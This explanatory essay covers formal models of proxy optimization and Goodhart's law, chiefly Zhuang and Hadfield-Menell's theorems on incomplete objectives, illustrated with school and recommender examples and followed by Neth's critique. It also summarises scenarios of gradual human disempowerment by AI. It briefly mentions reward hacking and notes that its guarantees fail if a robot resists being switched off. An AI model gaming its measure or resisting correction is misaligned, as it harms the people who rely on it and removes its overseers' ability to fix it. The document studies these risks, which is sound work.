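# Formal and simulation models of proxy optimization degrading unmeasured values

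## The claim the models try to make precise

Proxy optimization means pursuing a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. For example, schools pursue higher test scores as a proxy for education, and police forces pursue fewer reported crimes as a proxy for safety. Some AI safety researchers expect AI to make this practice far more powerful. They fear that whatever the measures leave out will slowly decline, even without a sudden AI takeover. Researchers have now made parts of this argument precise enough to check, using theorems, economic models and simulations.

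### A school and its test scores

Suppose a school teaches for 20 hours a week and inspectors rank it by its results in reading and arithmetic. Parents care about those results, but also about things no test covers, such as curiosity and getting along with other children. An *attribute* is one feature of the world that people value, represented by a number. This simplified example has only two attributes, tested skills and everything else, and each equals the weekly hours the school spends on it.

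*True utility* is a function that scores a state of the world by everything people value in it. Here it is the two numbers multiplied together, so a school with zero for either number is worth nothing. The *proxy* is the simpler measure that the school maximizes instead, here the tested number alone. It is a *subset proxy* because it depends on only some of the valued attributes. The untested part of school life is an *unmeasured attribute*. (A *tradeoff proxy* would include both parts but weight them differently from true utility.) The 20-hour week is the *resource constraint*, the limit that forces the school to give up some of one attribute to get more of the other. Each attribute has a *lower bound* of zero hours.

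| Tested hours (the proxy) | Untested hours | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 75 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 15 | 5 | 75 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

A school that starts with 5 tested hours benefits at first from raising its scores. Past 10 hours it is *overoptimizing*, which means pushing the proxy beyond the point where true utility begins to fall. By 20 hours the school is worthless, even though its scores are the highest they have been. This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy.

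The bad outcome depends on modeling assumptions that are easy to miss. If true utility were the sum of the two numbers, every way of dividing the week would score 20, and focusing on test scores would do no harm. If the school had idle hours, it could raise its scores for a while without harming anything else.

### Two informal accounts

The best-known form of the argument about AI comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with a voter called Bob. Anyone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Trial and error therefore works much better for persuading Bob than for helping him decide, and machine learning widens that gap because it can search through a huge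 number of strategies.

Christiano argues that people will use that power by building proxies, and that over time the proxies will stop tracking what they stood for. In his scenario, systems that run law enforcement to reduce complaints and make the public feel safe end up suppressing complaints and hiding failures. People notice and fix the measures for a while, but eventually the fixing becomes too complicated for human reasoning and is also handed over to trial and error with a measurable target. A state that slows its use of these systems falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

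Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The post also describes a second scenario, in which AI systems that seek influence cause a sudden breakdown. Both scenarios assume that people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. In the comments, Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. Christiano also agreed that, if they failed, a takeover by force might follow the slow decline within a year or so.

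Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument in which measurement plays a smaller part. They think economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, for example through voting and boycotts, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. Wages account for about 60 percent of US GDP and consumer spending for about 70 percent. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them educated and productive, while governments that depend on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens. If AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers, institutions will no longer depend on people in this way, and they can gradually stop serving human interests even while each AI system does what its operators specified.

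One of the paper's six core claims is that societal systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI systems may follow those rewards more effectively than humans do. Profit and economic growth have been tolerable proxies partly because nobody could raise them very far without human workers and customers. AI may remove that dependence, as if the school had found a way to raise its scores without keeping the children reasonably happy.

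### Three claims a model could state

*Optimizing a proxy lowers the values it omits.* A model of this claim needs only one optimizer, and the school example is already a small model of this kind. The modeller has to specify the attributes, the true utility, the proxy and the resource constraint. The model can then test whether true utility ends up below its starting level, which is a stronger finding than true utility falling short of the best possible level.

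*Competition keeps people using the proxy.* A model of this needs several actors and must specify what each loses by stopping. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that hand control to AI. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Clarke (2020) gives the example of police departments, which can meet their crime targets cheaply by using predictive algorithms, even biased ones. A police chief who sees the harm and stops using them will probably report more crime and have worse career prospects as a result. Clarke also draws on the colonization of New Zealand, where each Māori chief needed guns, regardless of how trade with the British affected the Māori as a whole.

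In the comments on Clarke's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah complicated the policing case by asking whether people would, on reflection, prefer more crime, higher costs and only human bias to less crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm. Clarke conceded the point. People may keep using a proxy because it is better than what they had before, and a model of competition must represent the difference between that and a trap.

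*Delegation removes the ability to correct course.* Delegation means handing a task or decision to another agent, here usually an AI system. A model of this claim must include time and a quantity that declines as people delegate, such as skill or bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the decline could start before AI is ready to take over, because firms and workers will stop investing in abilities they expect it to replace. Clarke adds that a society may come to rely on AI systems so heavily that it cannot function without them. By contrast, one commenter on Christiano's post thought people would use better AI to improve their own reasoning, in which case more capable AI would make correction easier.

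Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others, and the story changes considerably if one is false. If correction isn't difficult, a harmful proxy does serious damage, but people eventually fix it. Clarke emphasizes this point. In Christiano's slow scenario, AI systems don't directly cause human extinction, so it is an existential risk, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, only if the bad state locks in.

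### The critics' charge

The mildest complaint is that the claim is too vague to test, and some critics who say so are sympathetic to it. Clarke spent about 70 hours clarifying Christiano's slow scenario and still called it "quite thin" on whether the bad state would last and how bad it would be. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and finds that none exists even for military systems alone.

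Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more specifically that the feedback loops in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario all make matters worse and that people put up little organized opposition. Jedlička finds the lack of opposition implausible, given that English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. A scenario without resistance can't be used to work out how much resistance would stop the decline.

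A harsher version of the criticism is that no observation would ever count against the claim. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, but about a different claim, the prediction in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They argue that a theory of future AI must also predict something about earlier systems, because otherwise no data can refute it.

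The same objection applies to the slow story. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while as control slips away, and Kulveit and colleagues say that the economy might look healthy by traditional measures, so either a good or a bad economy would fit the story. Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, but they admit that there is often no outside reference point for how well an institution serves people. Barnett and colleagues accept that some risks have precedents in existing AI. One of their examples is reward hacking, a form of proxy optimization in which a system scores well on its training measure without doing the intended job.

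In the remaining version, all this is an ordinary social problem. The economist Robin Hanson made this case soon after Christiano's post appeared, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson 2019). He reads the post as a story about agency failure, in which someone hires an agent, cannot see everything the agent knows and does, and gets less than they wanted. Economists have studied this at length, usually with models that assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely clever. The losses in these models are typically modest.

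Hanson finds it plausible that losses grow roughly in step with gains, so that twice as much activity produces about twice as much value and about twice as much waste. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who must hire people to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child does worse when the candidates are smarter. Christiano had already granted that in the short term the trouble would resemble corporate lobbying and the familiar problems of controlling agents in human institutions. They disagree about whether better agents can leave their principal worse off in absolute terms. In the school example, Hanson expects true utility to keep rising, though by less than it could, while Christiano expects it to rise and then fall.

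### Theorems, equations and simulations

A theorem proves that a conclusion holds in every case that meets its assumptions. For example, suppose a school is worth nothing if it does no untested work, and worth something whenever it does some tested and some untested work. Then spending the whole week on tested work is worse than any mixture. A survey of schools couldn't refute this, but it could show that real schools don't meet the assumptions, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply to them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on incomplete objectives is this general kind of result.

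An equation model tracks how a few quantities change over time. Suppose teachers who rely on software for lesson planning lose 10 percent of their remaining planning skill each year. Their skill falls below half its original level in the seventh year, or in the fourteenth if they lose 5 percent a year. Such a model can show how fast a decline happens and whether it becomes self-reinforcing past some point, but the results depend on the rates chosen. Choosing rates so that the output matches data is called *calibration*. Without it, the modeller has shown what would happen at some set of rates, but not that any actual school has those rates.

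In an *agent-based model*, many actors follow set rules and the researcher watches for the overall pattern. A program might simulate a hundred schools, each copying the timetable of its highest-scoring neighbour, while parents move their children to higher-ranked schools. If art lessons disappear from all hundred, the modeller has shown that these rules can produce the loss without any school intending it. To investigate whether the loss must happen, modellers usually run the program many times with different rules and starting points. Calibration also helps somewhat, but quite different rules can reproduce the same data.

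## Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on incomplete objectives

The claim that optimizing a proxy lowers the values it omits is the easiest of the three to express mathematically. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when such optimization leaves people worse off than before it began. The paper, accepted by the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, opens with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because that included his food. His wish left out most of what he wanted, and the model covers that kind of omission in general.

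### The model

The model describes the world with L numbers, one for each attribute a person values. A list of these numbers is a state, s. True utility U(s) is continuous, meaning it never jumps, and it rises whenever any attribute rises.

The resource constraint uses a second continuous function, C(s), which also rises with every attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, so C works like the resources used minus the resources available. Each attribute has its own lower bound.

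The person cannot change the world directly and has to work through an optimizer, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the robot. Because listing every valued attribute would be impractical, the person chooses J of them, where J is less than L, and writes a subset proxy, which depends only on those attributes and rises with each. The theorem does not cover tradeoff proxies, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which some of those are catastrophic too.

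The robot starts from a given state and changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states. In the long run it brings the proxy to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the robot, so their main results hold for any optimization method. The model doesn't fix the robot's speed, so it doesn't determine how soon any harm would arrive.

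In the model, the proxy always rises with its attributes, so no value is high enough to stop optimizing. The model therefore doesn't cover a school that only has to get 80 percent of its pupils through a test and may then turn to other things.

The paper's running example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes:

- advertising revenue
- the quality of users' engagement
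- the diversity of the content
- the well-being of the community

True utility is the sum of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The model represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space by requiring the squares of these four numbers to sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers use revenue and engagement quality as the proxy. At the start, the system ranks posts by date or at random, so diversity and well-being are high.

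### Where the unmeasured attributes end up

Theorem 1 concerns a robot that settles at some final state. In that state, every unmeasured attribute is at its lower bound.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has settled on a state where diversity is still above its lower bound. Lowering diversity very slightly doesn't change the proxy, which doesn't depend on diversity, but it reduces the cost C, which depends on every attribute. This leaves a little of the budget unused, and because C is continuous, revenue can rise slightly without exceeding the budget. The resulting state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than the original state, which contradicts the assumption that the robot had settled.

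The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that C rises with every attribute, which means that all the attributes compete for the same resource. Many real attributes don't compete this way. If happy children learn to read faster, then up to a point, raising happiness lowers C and makes higher test scores possible. A school that maximizes its scores would then keep its pupils fairly happy, even though nobody measures happiness.

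This resembles the protection that Kulveit and colleagues think people now have because economies and states cannot run without them. In the model's terms, they fear that AI will turn human welfare from something the proxy depends on into something that merely competes with it. Theorem 1 applies only after that change and can't show whether the change will happen.

Theorem 1 also does not establish whether anyone is worse off, since true utility does not appear in its proof. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a state with every unmeasured attribute at its minimum may still be optimal.

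### The recommender in numbers

The paper plots the recommender example without giving a numerical starting state, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. Their squares (1, 1, 49 and 49) sum to 100, the most the constraint allows, so one attribute can rise only if another falls. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the two measured attributes, and the robot raises both equally while lowering the other two equally.

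| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises from 16 to 20, the highest value of any feasible state, and then falls to about 14.1. This is lower than where it began, so the designers would have done better to keep the random ranking.

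When the proxy reaches 14, which is 99 percent of its maximum, true utility is back at its starting value of 16, so an optimizer that stopped there would have done no net harm. Raising the proxy by the last 0.14 lowers true utility by almost 2 points, because diversity and well-being are by then so low that cutting them further frees hardly any resources.

The outcome also depends on how many attributes the proxy omits and how low those attributes can fall. If the designers had also measured diversity, the robot would have raised the three measured attributes to about 5.8 each and reduced well-being to zero. True utility would then be about 17.3, above the starting 16 but below the maximum of 20. If diversity and well-being had a lower bound of 1 instead of 0, optimizing the original two-attribute proxy would have left true utility at its starting value of 16.

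### When the loss can be as large as you like

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimization must eventually push true utility below any given level. One is about the shape of the problem, and the other is about the lower bounds.

The first condition is *compactness*. Ignoring the lower bounds for now, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have true utility of at least u must be compact for every u. This means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any one direction therefore leads to a state that either violates C(s) ≤ 0 or has true utility below u.

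If it does hold, then for any level u, any subset proxy of the kind described above, and any unmeasured attribute, there is some threshold with the following property. If that attribute's lower bound is below the threshold, then optimizing the proxy eventually takes true utility to u or lower, whatever route the robot follows. (If the proxy keeps dipping on its way up, true utility may recover between dips, but it keeps returning to u or lower.)

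The argument runs as follows:

1. Consider only the states with true utility of at least u. Because this collection is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy value in the collection.
2. Start from that state and repeat the trick from Theorem 1. Lower an unmeasured attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. If the lower bound is low enough to allow this, the new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value.
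3. So the highest proxy value overall is greater than any proxy value available at utility u or above.
4. As the robot approaches that overall maximum, it must therefore leave the states with utility of at least u and stay out of them.

Conversely, if compactness fails for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy that omits at least one attribute and a path along which the proxy rises to its limit while true utility keeps returning to u or higher. Compactness is therefore necessary and sufficient for every incomplete proxy to be dangerous, given low enough lower bounds.

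The threshold depends on u, so a larger loss requires a more extreme lower bound. With fixed lower bounds, true utility cannot fall below its value when all L attributes are at their minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write in summary that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", which is true only if some unmeasured attribute can fall without limit. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement that accompanied the submitted version, states the same theorem but names only compactness as its key criterion, while the published paper also lists the lower-bound condition.

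The recommender example does not meet the theorem's assumptions, although the paper presents it as if it does. The model requires C to rise with every attribute everywhere, but the square of a negative number falls as the number rises, so a diversity of −3 uses as much of the budget as a diversity of 3. The robot gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero, so true utility ends at 14.1 however low the bounds are. The example therefore shows a loss of about 2 points from the chosen start, not an arbitrarily large one.

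A small change to the example makes any loss possible, given a low enough bound on the attributes. An attribute above zero still uses resources equal to its square, but one below zero frees resources equal to its distance from zero. Negative well-being could represent a community whose members harm each other. If diversity and well-being can each fall to −10, the robot ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.7 each and true utility at about −4.5. If they can fall to −100, true utility ends at about −176.

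### Sensitivity and diminishing returns

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a simpler test based on what they call *sensitivity*. The sensitivity of an attribute is the rate at which true utility rises with it, divided by the rate at which cost rises with it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the utility a person would gain from one more small unit of resources spent on it. In the recommender example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 1/2, while diversity and well-being have 1/14. A small unit of resources does seven times as much good in the first pair as in the second, so optimizing the proxy helps. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 1/10. After that, the measured pair has the lower sensitivity, and every further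 transfer does net harm.

Proposition 1 lists three properties that together guarantee compactness:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute rises, and it approaches zero as the attribute grows without limit.
- U and C are both additively separable, which means that each is a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. The value and cost of more diversity then don't depend on how much revenue there is.
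- The cost of raising any attribute by one unit never falls below some fixed positive amount.

To see why these properties are enough, suppose the world moves steadily in one direction. If no attribute falls, resource use keeps growing until it exceeds the limit, so at least one attribute must fall to free resources for those that rise. The sensitivities of the rising attributes shrink towards zero, while those of the falling attributes stay the same or grow. Past some point, each unit of resources moved from a falling attribute to a rising one loses more utility than it gains, and the gap never closes. True utility then falls without limit. The sum of squares fails the third property because its slope is zero when an attribute is zero.

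In this model, losses grow in proportion to gains, as Hanson expects, when sensitivities are constant. If a unit of resources always yields 3 points of utility in a measured attribute and 1 point in an unmeasured one, each unit transferred to the measured attribute gains 3 points and loses 1, so true utility rises until nothing is left to transfer. Christiano instead expects true utility to rise and then fall, which happens when sensitivities change enough that the unmeasured attribute becomes the more sensitive one.

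Diminishing returns are a standard assumption in economics and a plausible one here. The tenth hour of test practice in a week probably teaches a child less than the first. But the theorem also requires that the unmeasured attributes can fall far enough for the reversal to outweigh the earlier gains. Hanson could accept everything in Proposition 1 and still expect modest losses, on the grounds that real institutions keep most things people value from falling below a certain level.

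### Holding everything else still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of the two. For all three, they keep the compactness condition and also assume that U and C are smooth, that U is concave (no increasing returns), and that C is convex (no falling marginal costs).

The simplest remedy is to forbid the robot from changing any unmeasured attribute. The person sets the proxy equal to true utility with the unmeasured attributes frozen at their starting values. The proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot can reach, so Proposition 2, that raising one raises the other, holds almost by definition.

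The remedy is safe but may achieve little. In the recommender example it achieves nothing, because diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and engagement quality are already at the best values the remaining 2 units allow. The remedy works better when resources are idle. If diversity and well-being had started at 5 each, with revenue and engagement quality still at 1, the robot could have used the idle resources to raise both measured attributes to 5 and reach the optimum of 20.

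Enforcing the rule is the harder problem, because a designer who can't list the unmeasured attributes can't easily tell a robot to leave them alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this and point to research on impact minimization, which tries to limit a system's overall effect on the world without a list of what matters.

In one of the four reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* published by NeurIPS (2020), the reviewer doubted that requiring a robot to keep all unmeasured attributes constant would be desirable, even if the rule were easy to enforce. If the world contains a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy, the robot will have to keep cutting the tree. The rule makes sense only if the robot causes every change. After the rebuttal, the reviewer left the evaluation unchanged, writing that the reply had not really addressed these comments.

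### Changing the proxy in time

The second remedy lets the person intervene at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at what has happened so far, then keeps the current proxy, replaces it, or switches the robot off.

Proposition 3 shows that the ability to intervene does not by itself guarantee any gain in true utility. The worst robot the model allows raises a measured attribute by a tiny amount while greatly reducing an unmeasured one, as if the recommender destroyed most of its content diversity to earn one extra cent. This counts as optimization because the proxy has gone up. If the person lets such a robot run for any time at all, true utility can fall before the next chance to intervene. The best guaranteed gain is therefore zero, which the person gets by switching the robot off at once.

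To get a better result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it may sacrifice unmeasured attributes, but never pointlessly. It moves to a state only if no other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while keeping every attribute at least as close to its present value and at least one attribute closer.

Theorem 3 gives a way for the person to choose a helpful proxy when the robot is efficient. The person measures the J attributes with the highest sensitivities at the current state and sets the proxy equal to true utility with the other attributes fixed at their current values. The robot can still change those other attributes; they are fixed only in the formula. Within some region around the current state, any increase in the proxy that an efficient robot can make also increases true utility, because resources can only flow from less sensitive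 attributes to more sensitive ones. Sensitivities shift as the robot moves, but over a short enough distance the shift is too small to cancel the gain.

The safe region is limited, so the person has to choose a new proxy before the robot leaves it. Proposition 4 therefore limits the robot's speed to ε. If the person intervenes every δ units of time, the robot travels at most ε × δ between interventions. True utility rises throughout as long as that distance fits inside the safe region, so the person has to intervene ten times as often if the robot works ten times as fast.

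In Christiano's scenario, people can't keep up with repairs to their measures because the repairs become too complicated. Under Proposition 4, people can also fall behind by making repairs too late, even when they understand each one. Flo, a contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even when the robot's changes are reversible. The model assumes that the person can always intervene, so the guarantee would not hold if the robot resisted being switched off or having its proxy changed.

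The guarantee can also lapse before true utility reaches its maximum. It requires the J measured attributes to be strictly more sensitive than all the others, which is impossible once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied. Suppose the recommender starts with three attributes at 1 and the fourth at about 9.8, and the designers can measure only two at a time. The first three all have a sensitivity of 1/2, so no two attributes are strictly more sensitive than the rest. Theorem 3 therefore does not guarantee a safe next step, even though true utility is about 12.8, far below the possible 20.

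The reviewer who raised the growing tree also had a more basic objection, that working out sensitivities seems to require knowing both U and C, and a person who knew U could simply give it to the robot. This is a strong objection, though the reviewer slightly overstates what the person needs to know. Theorem 3 requires the order of sensitivities at the current state and true utility for a few attributes near that state, not all of U. A head teacher may know that the school now neglects friendship without being able to write down the value of every possible school. But the objection stands for attributes whose importance nobody has noticed, which are the ones that most worry people who study misspecified goals.

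It is an open question whether updating would work outside the model. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove results about fixed objectives in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* and leave to future work when continual updating can avert catastrophe. They also consider it unclear whether catastrophic scenarios like those Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe are easily avoidable.

### Combining the two

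The two remedies are guaranteed to reach the best feasible state only when combined. In Proposition 5, at each interval the person picks a proxy that covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed.

In the recommender example, this method can reach the optimum in two trades. Suppose the designers start from (1, 1, 7, 7) and first pair revenue with diversity. The squares of these two attributes sum to 50, so the robot brings both to 5, and true utility rises from 16 to 18. Engagement quality is now the most sensitive attribute and well-being the least. The robot brings those to 5 as well, and true utility reaches its maximum of 20. The method also works from the state where Theorem 3 failed, with three attributes at 1 and one at 9.8, and reaches the optimum in three trades.

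In general, each trade raises true utility, which has a maximum, so the process has to converge. Away from the lower bounds, it can stop only where all sensitivities are equal and the budget is fully spent, because otherwise another trade would help. Since U is concave and C is convex, any such state is the best one overall. (The published proof swaps the derivatives of U and C in two of its lines. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* has them the right way round.)

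This is the strongest positive result in the paper, and it also requires the strongest assumptions. The robot must leave all the other attributes unchanged, and the person must know which attributes are the most and least sensitive and be able to include any attribute in a proxy when its turn comes. The second trade above needs a measure of community well-being, which the designers originally left out because it was so hard to measure. The limit on proxies in Proposition 5 is thus a limit on how many attributes a person can measure at once, while the informal stories are mostly about things that nobody can ever measure well. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* raises this objection to the remedies and also argues that compactness is the wrong condition for identifying harmful proxies.

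### What the reviewers objected to

The four NeurIPS reviewers found no errors in the theorems, although not all checked the proofs in detail. They disagreed about whether the theorems were worth proving.

Two of the reviewers thought the results were close to obvious. The first restated each result in a sentence of plain English and found mostly simple intuitions. Theorem 3 and Proposition 4, for example, reduced to the familiar fact that small enough steps uphill take you uphill. This reviewer also complained that the paper seemed more general than it was, because a casual reader would not notice how much the results depended on utility and cost rising with every attribute. The second reviewer thought it was easy to construct examples in which a user loses a lot from a partial objective, and wanted the model to connect with established models of human choice and of reinforcement learning.

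The charge of obviousness is fair for Theorem 1, whose proof takes only a few sentences. As the third reviewer pointed out, the AI researcher Stuart Russell had already observed that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often set the others to extreme values. The reviewer counted the formal version as a strength, and Theorem 2 does add to Russell's remark. An extreme value of one attribute isn't always a net loss, and Theorem 2 distinguishes the cases where it must become one from those where it need not.

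The first reviewer also suggested using linear utility functions and convex constraints throughout, illustrated with pictures, and raised the paper's score to 7 after Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed. The published theorems remain general, but the recommender example uses a linear utility function and convex constraints.

The third reviewer questioned a claim that the paper had identified a situation where interaction between person and robot is necessary. The results show only that interaction is sufficient, and only under strong assumptions. The published abstract calls interactivity "desirable".

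The fourth reviewer rejected the whole set-up because it seemed to require an AI system that can carry out arbitrary tasks, whereas real systems had narrow purposes and engineers tested their objectives before using them. That described most AI in 2020 reasonably well, but the point about narrow purposes is much weaker now that general-purpose systems are in wide use. It was never decisive against the mathematics, which applies equally to a narrow system that affects several things people value, such as the recommender.

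The same reviewer doubted that a list of numbers and a single utility score can capture human preferences at all. People often have several goals that they can't rank against each other, and their preferences may change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences, limited human rationality and ways to combine several people's preferences to future work. In the recommender example, users, advertisers and the company might each weigh revenue against well-being differently, in which case there would be no single peak at 20 for optimization to overshoot.

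In explaining the decision to accept the paper, the NeurIPS meta-reviewer grouped the objections into three: doubtful relevance to current systems, conditions that were hard to understand, and the philosophical worry. The meta-reviewer thought the authors could make the conditions clearer and that the paper's contribution outweighed the other two objections, because it put "accepted lore" into a form that later researchers could discuss and build on.

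## Neth's conditions for when a proxy does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used compactness to identify when pushing the unmeasured attributes to their lower bounds must do harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 paper forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth proposes replacing compactness with two conditions. These compare the final state with the best possible state and with the starting state.

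### Happiness and beauty

Neth's main example has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and true utility is their sum. The resource constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of an attribute uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. Neither attribute can fall below 0. The best feasible state splits the resource equally, with both attributes at about 3.32 and true utility at about 6.64.

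Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. The optimizer raises happiness as far as it can, which reduces beauty (y) to 0. Beauty still uses one unit of the budget at that point (2^0 = 1), which leaves 19 for happiness. Happiness and true utility therefore both end at about 4.25. This is a loss of about 1.75 if the world started at (3, 3), with a true utility of 6, but a gain of about 0.25 if it started at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4.

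Compactness holds in this example wherever the world starts, so it can't explain why only one of the two starts leads to harm. The lower bound on beauty prevents harm when the world starts at (2, 2). Neth's first objection to compactness is that it leads to harm only if some lower bound is low enough, and in a real case it might not be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this requirement in their theorem, so Neth is disputing how much the theorem explains, not whether its proof is correct.

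The example changes a great deal if beauty can become negative, as ugliness:

| Lower bound on beauty | Final happiness | Final true utility | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | −2.71 | −0.71 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |

A bound just below −0.26 is enough to turn the gain from (2, 2) into a loss, but the very large losses in the last row also require an optimizer that keeps pursuing tiny gains. Happiness can never exceed about 4.32, because 2^x can't exceed 20, so the optimizer gives up the last ten units of beauty for only 0.07 of happiness. If it stopped once giving up another unit of beauty added less than 0.01 to happiness, it would stop at a beauty of −2 and a true utility of 2.3, however low the bound was. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimizer keeps pursuing such gains,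 but a firm with other uses for its time would probably stop much sooner.

### Utility with a floor

Neth's second objection is that compactness excludes every true utility function that is bounded below, meaning that there is a limit to how bad things can get. With such a function, every feasible state has a true utility at or above the bound. Without lower bounds on the attributes themselves, the set of these states is unbounded and therefore not compact, because lowering an attribute of a feasible state always leaves it feasible.

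To show that the floor makes no difference to the harm, Neth squashes true utility with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, but the squashed function ranks every pair of states as x + y does. The best state is still about (3.32, 3.32), and maximizing happiness still leads to about (4.25, 0), which is worse than (3, 3).

This objection is decisive if compactness is supposed to explain why proxies do harm in general. It is less damaging to the theorem itself, which is about when losses can be arbitrarily large, because they can't be if utility has a floor. But a bounded loss can still be catastrophic. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues keep true reward between −1 and 1 and still prove that a sufficiently capable optimizer brings about catastrophe unless its proxy contains an enormous amount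 of information about what people want. They also make a strong assumption, that the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of the others.

Compactness also doesn't depend on which attribute the proxy measures. Suppose the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, both attributes have a lower bound of 0, and true utility is x + 2y. Compactness fails here because x can fall forever while y rises to compensate. Neth points out that no harm follows if the proxy is y, because the proxy and true utility both reach their maximum at (0, 5). But if the proxy is x, the world ends up at (5, 0) with a true utility of 5, down from 7 if it started at (1, 3).

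### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth's own conditions each apply to a particular proxy:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest possible true utility, at least one unmeasured attribute is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some unmeasured attribute is above its lower bound in the starting state, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound has lower true utility than the starting state.

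Minimal Balance and Actual Balance both imply harm. If the optimizer settles on a state, all the unmeasured attributes are at their lower bounds there. Under Minimal Balance, no such state is best, so the optimizer has missed the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, every such state is worse than the starting state, so true utility must eventually fall below its starting level.

In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has plenty of beauty. True utility is at most 4.25 when beauty is 0, so Actual Balance holds for any starting state with true utility above that. It holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

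Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy represents only some of these people, and a reasonable bargain wouldn't leave all the others with the minimum. The analogy is suggestive but doesn't hold in every case. If x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y, the best state leaves x with nothing, because each unit of resources always adds twice as much utility in y as in x.

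Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. It fails in the recommender example, even though optimizing revenue and engagement quality reduced true utility from 16 to 14.1. With either diversity or well-being at zero, the other three attributes could still total 17.3, more than the starting 16. Only losing both is sure to be worse than the start. A weaker condition would cover this case and still imply harm: every feasible state with *all* the unmeasured attributes at their lower bounds is worse than the starting state.

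Both conditions have the advantage of assuming less about the utility function. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank, so squashing true utility affects neither. Someone who doubts that numbers can measure value could still accept either one.

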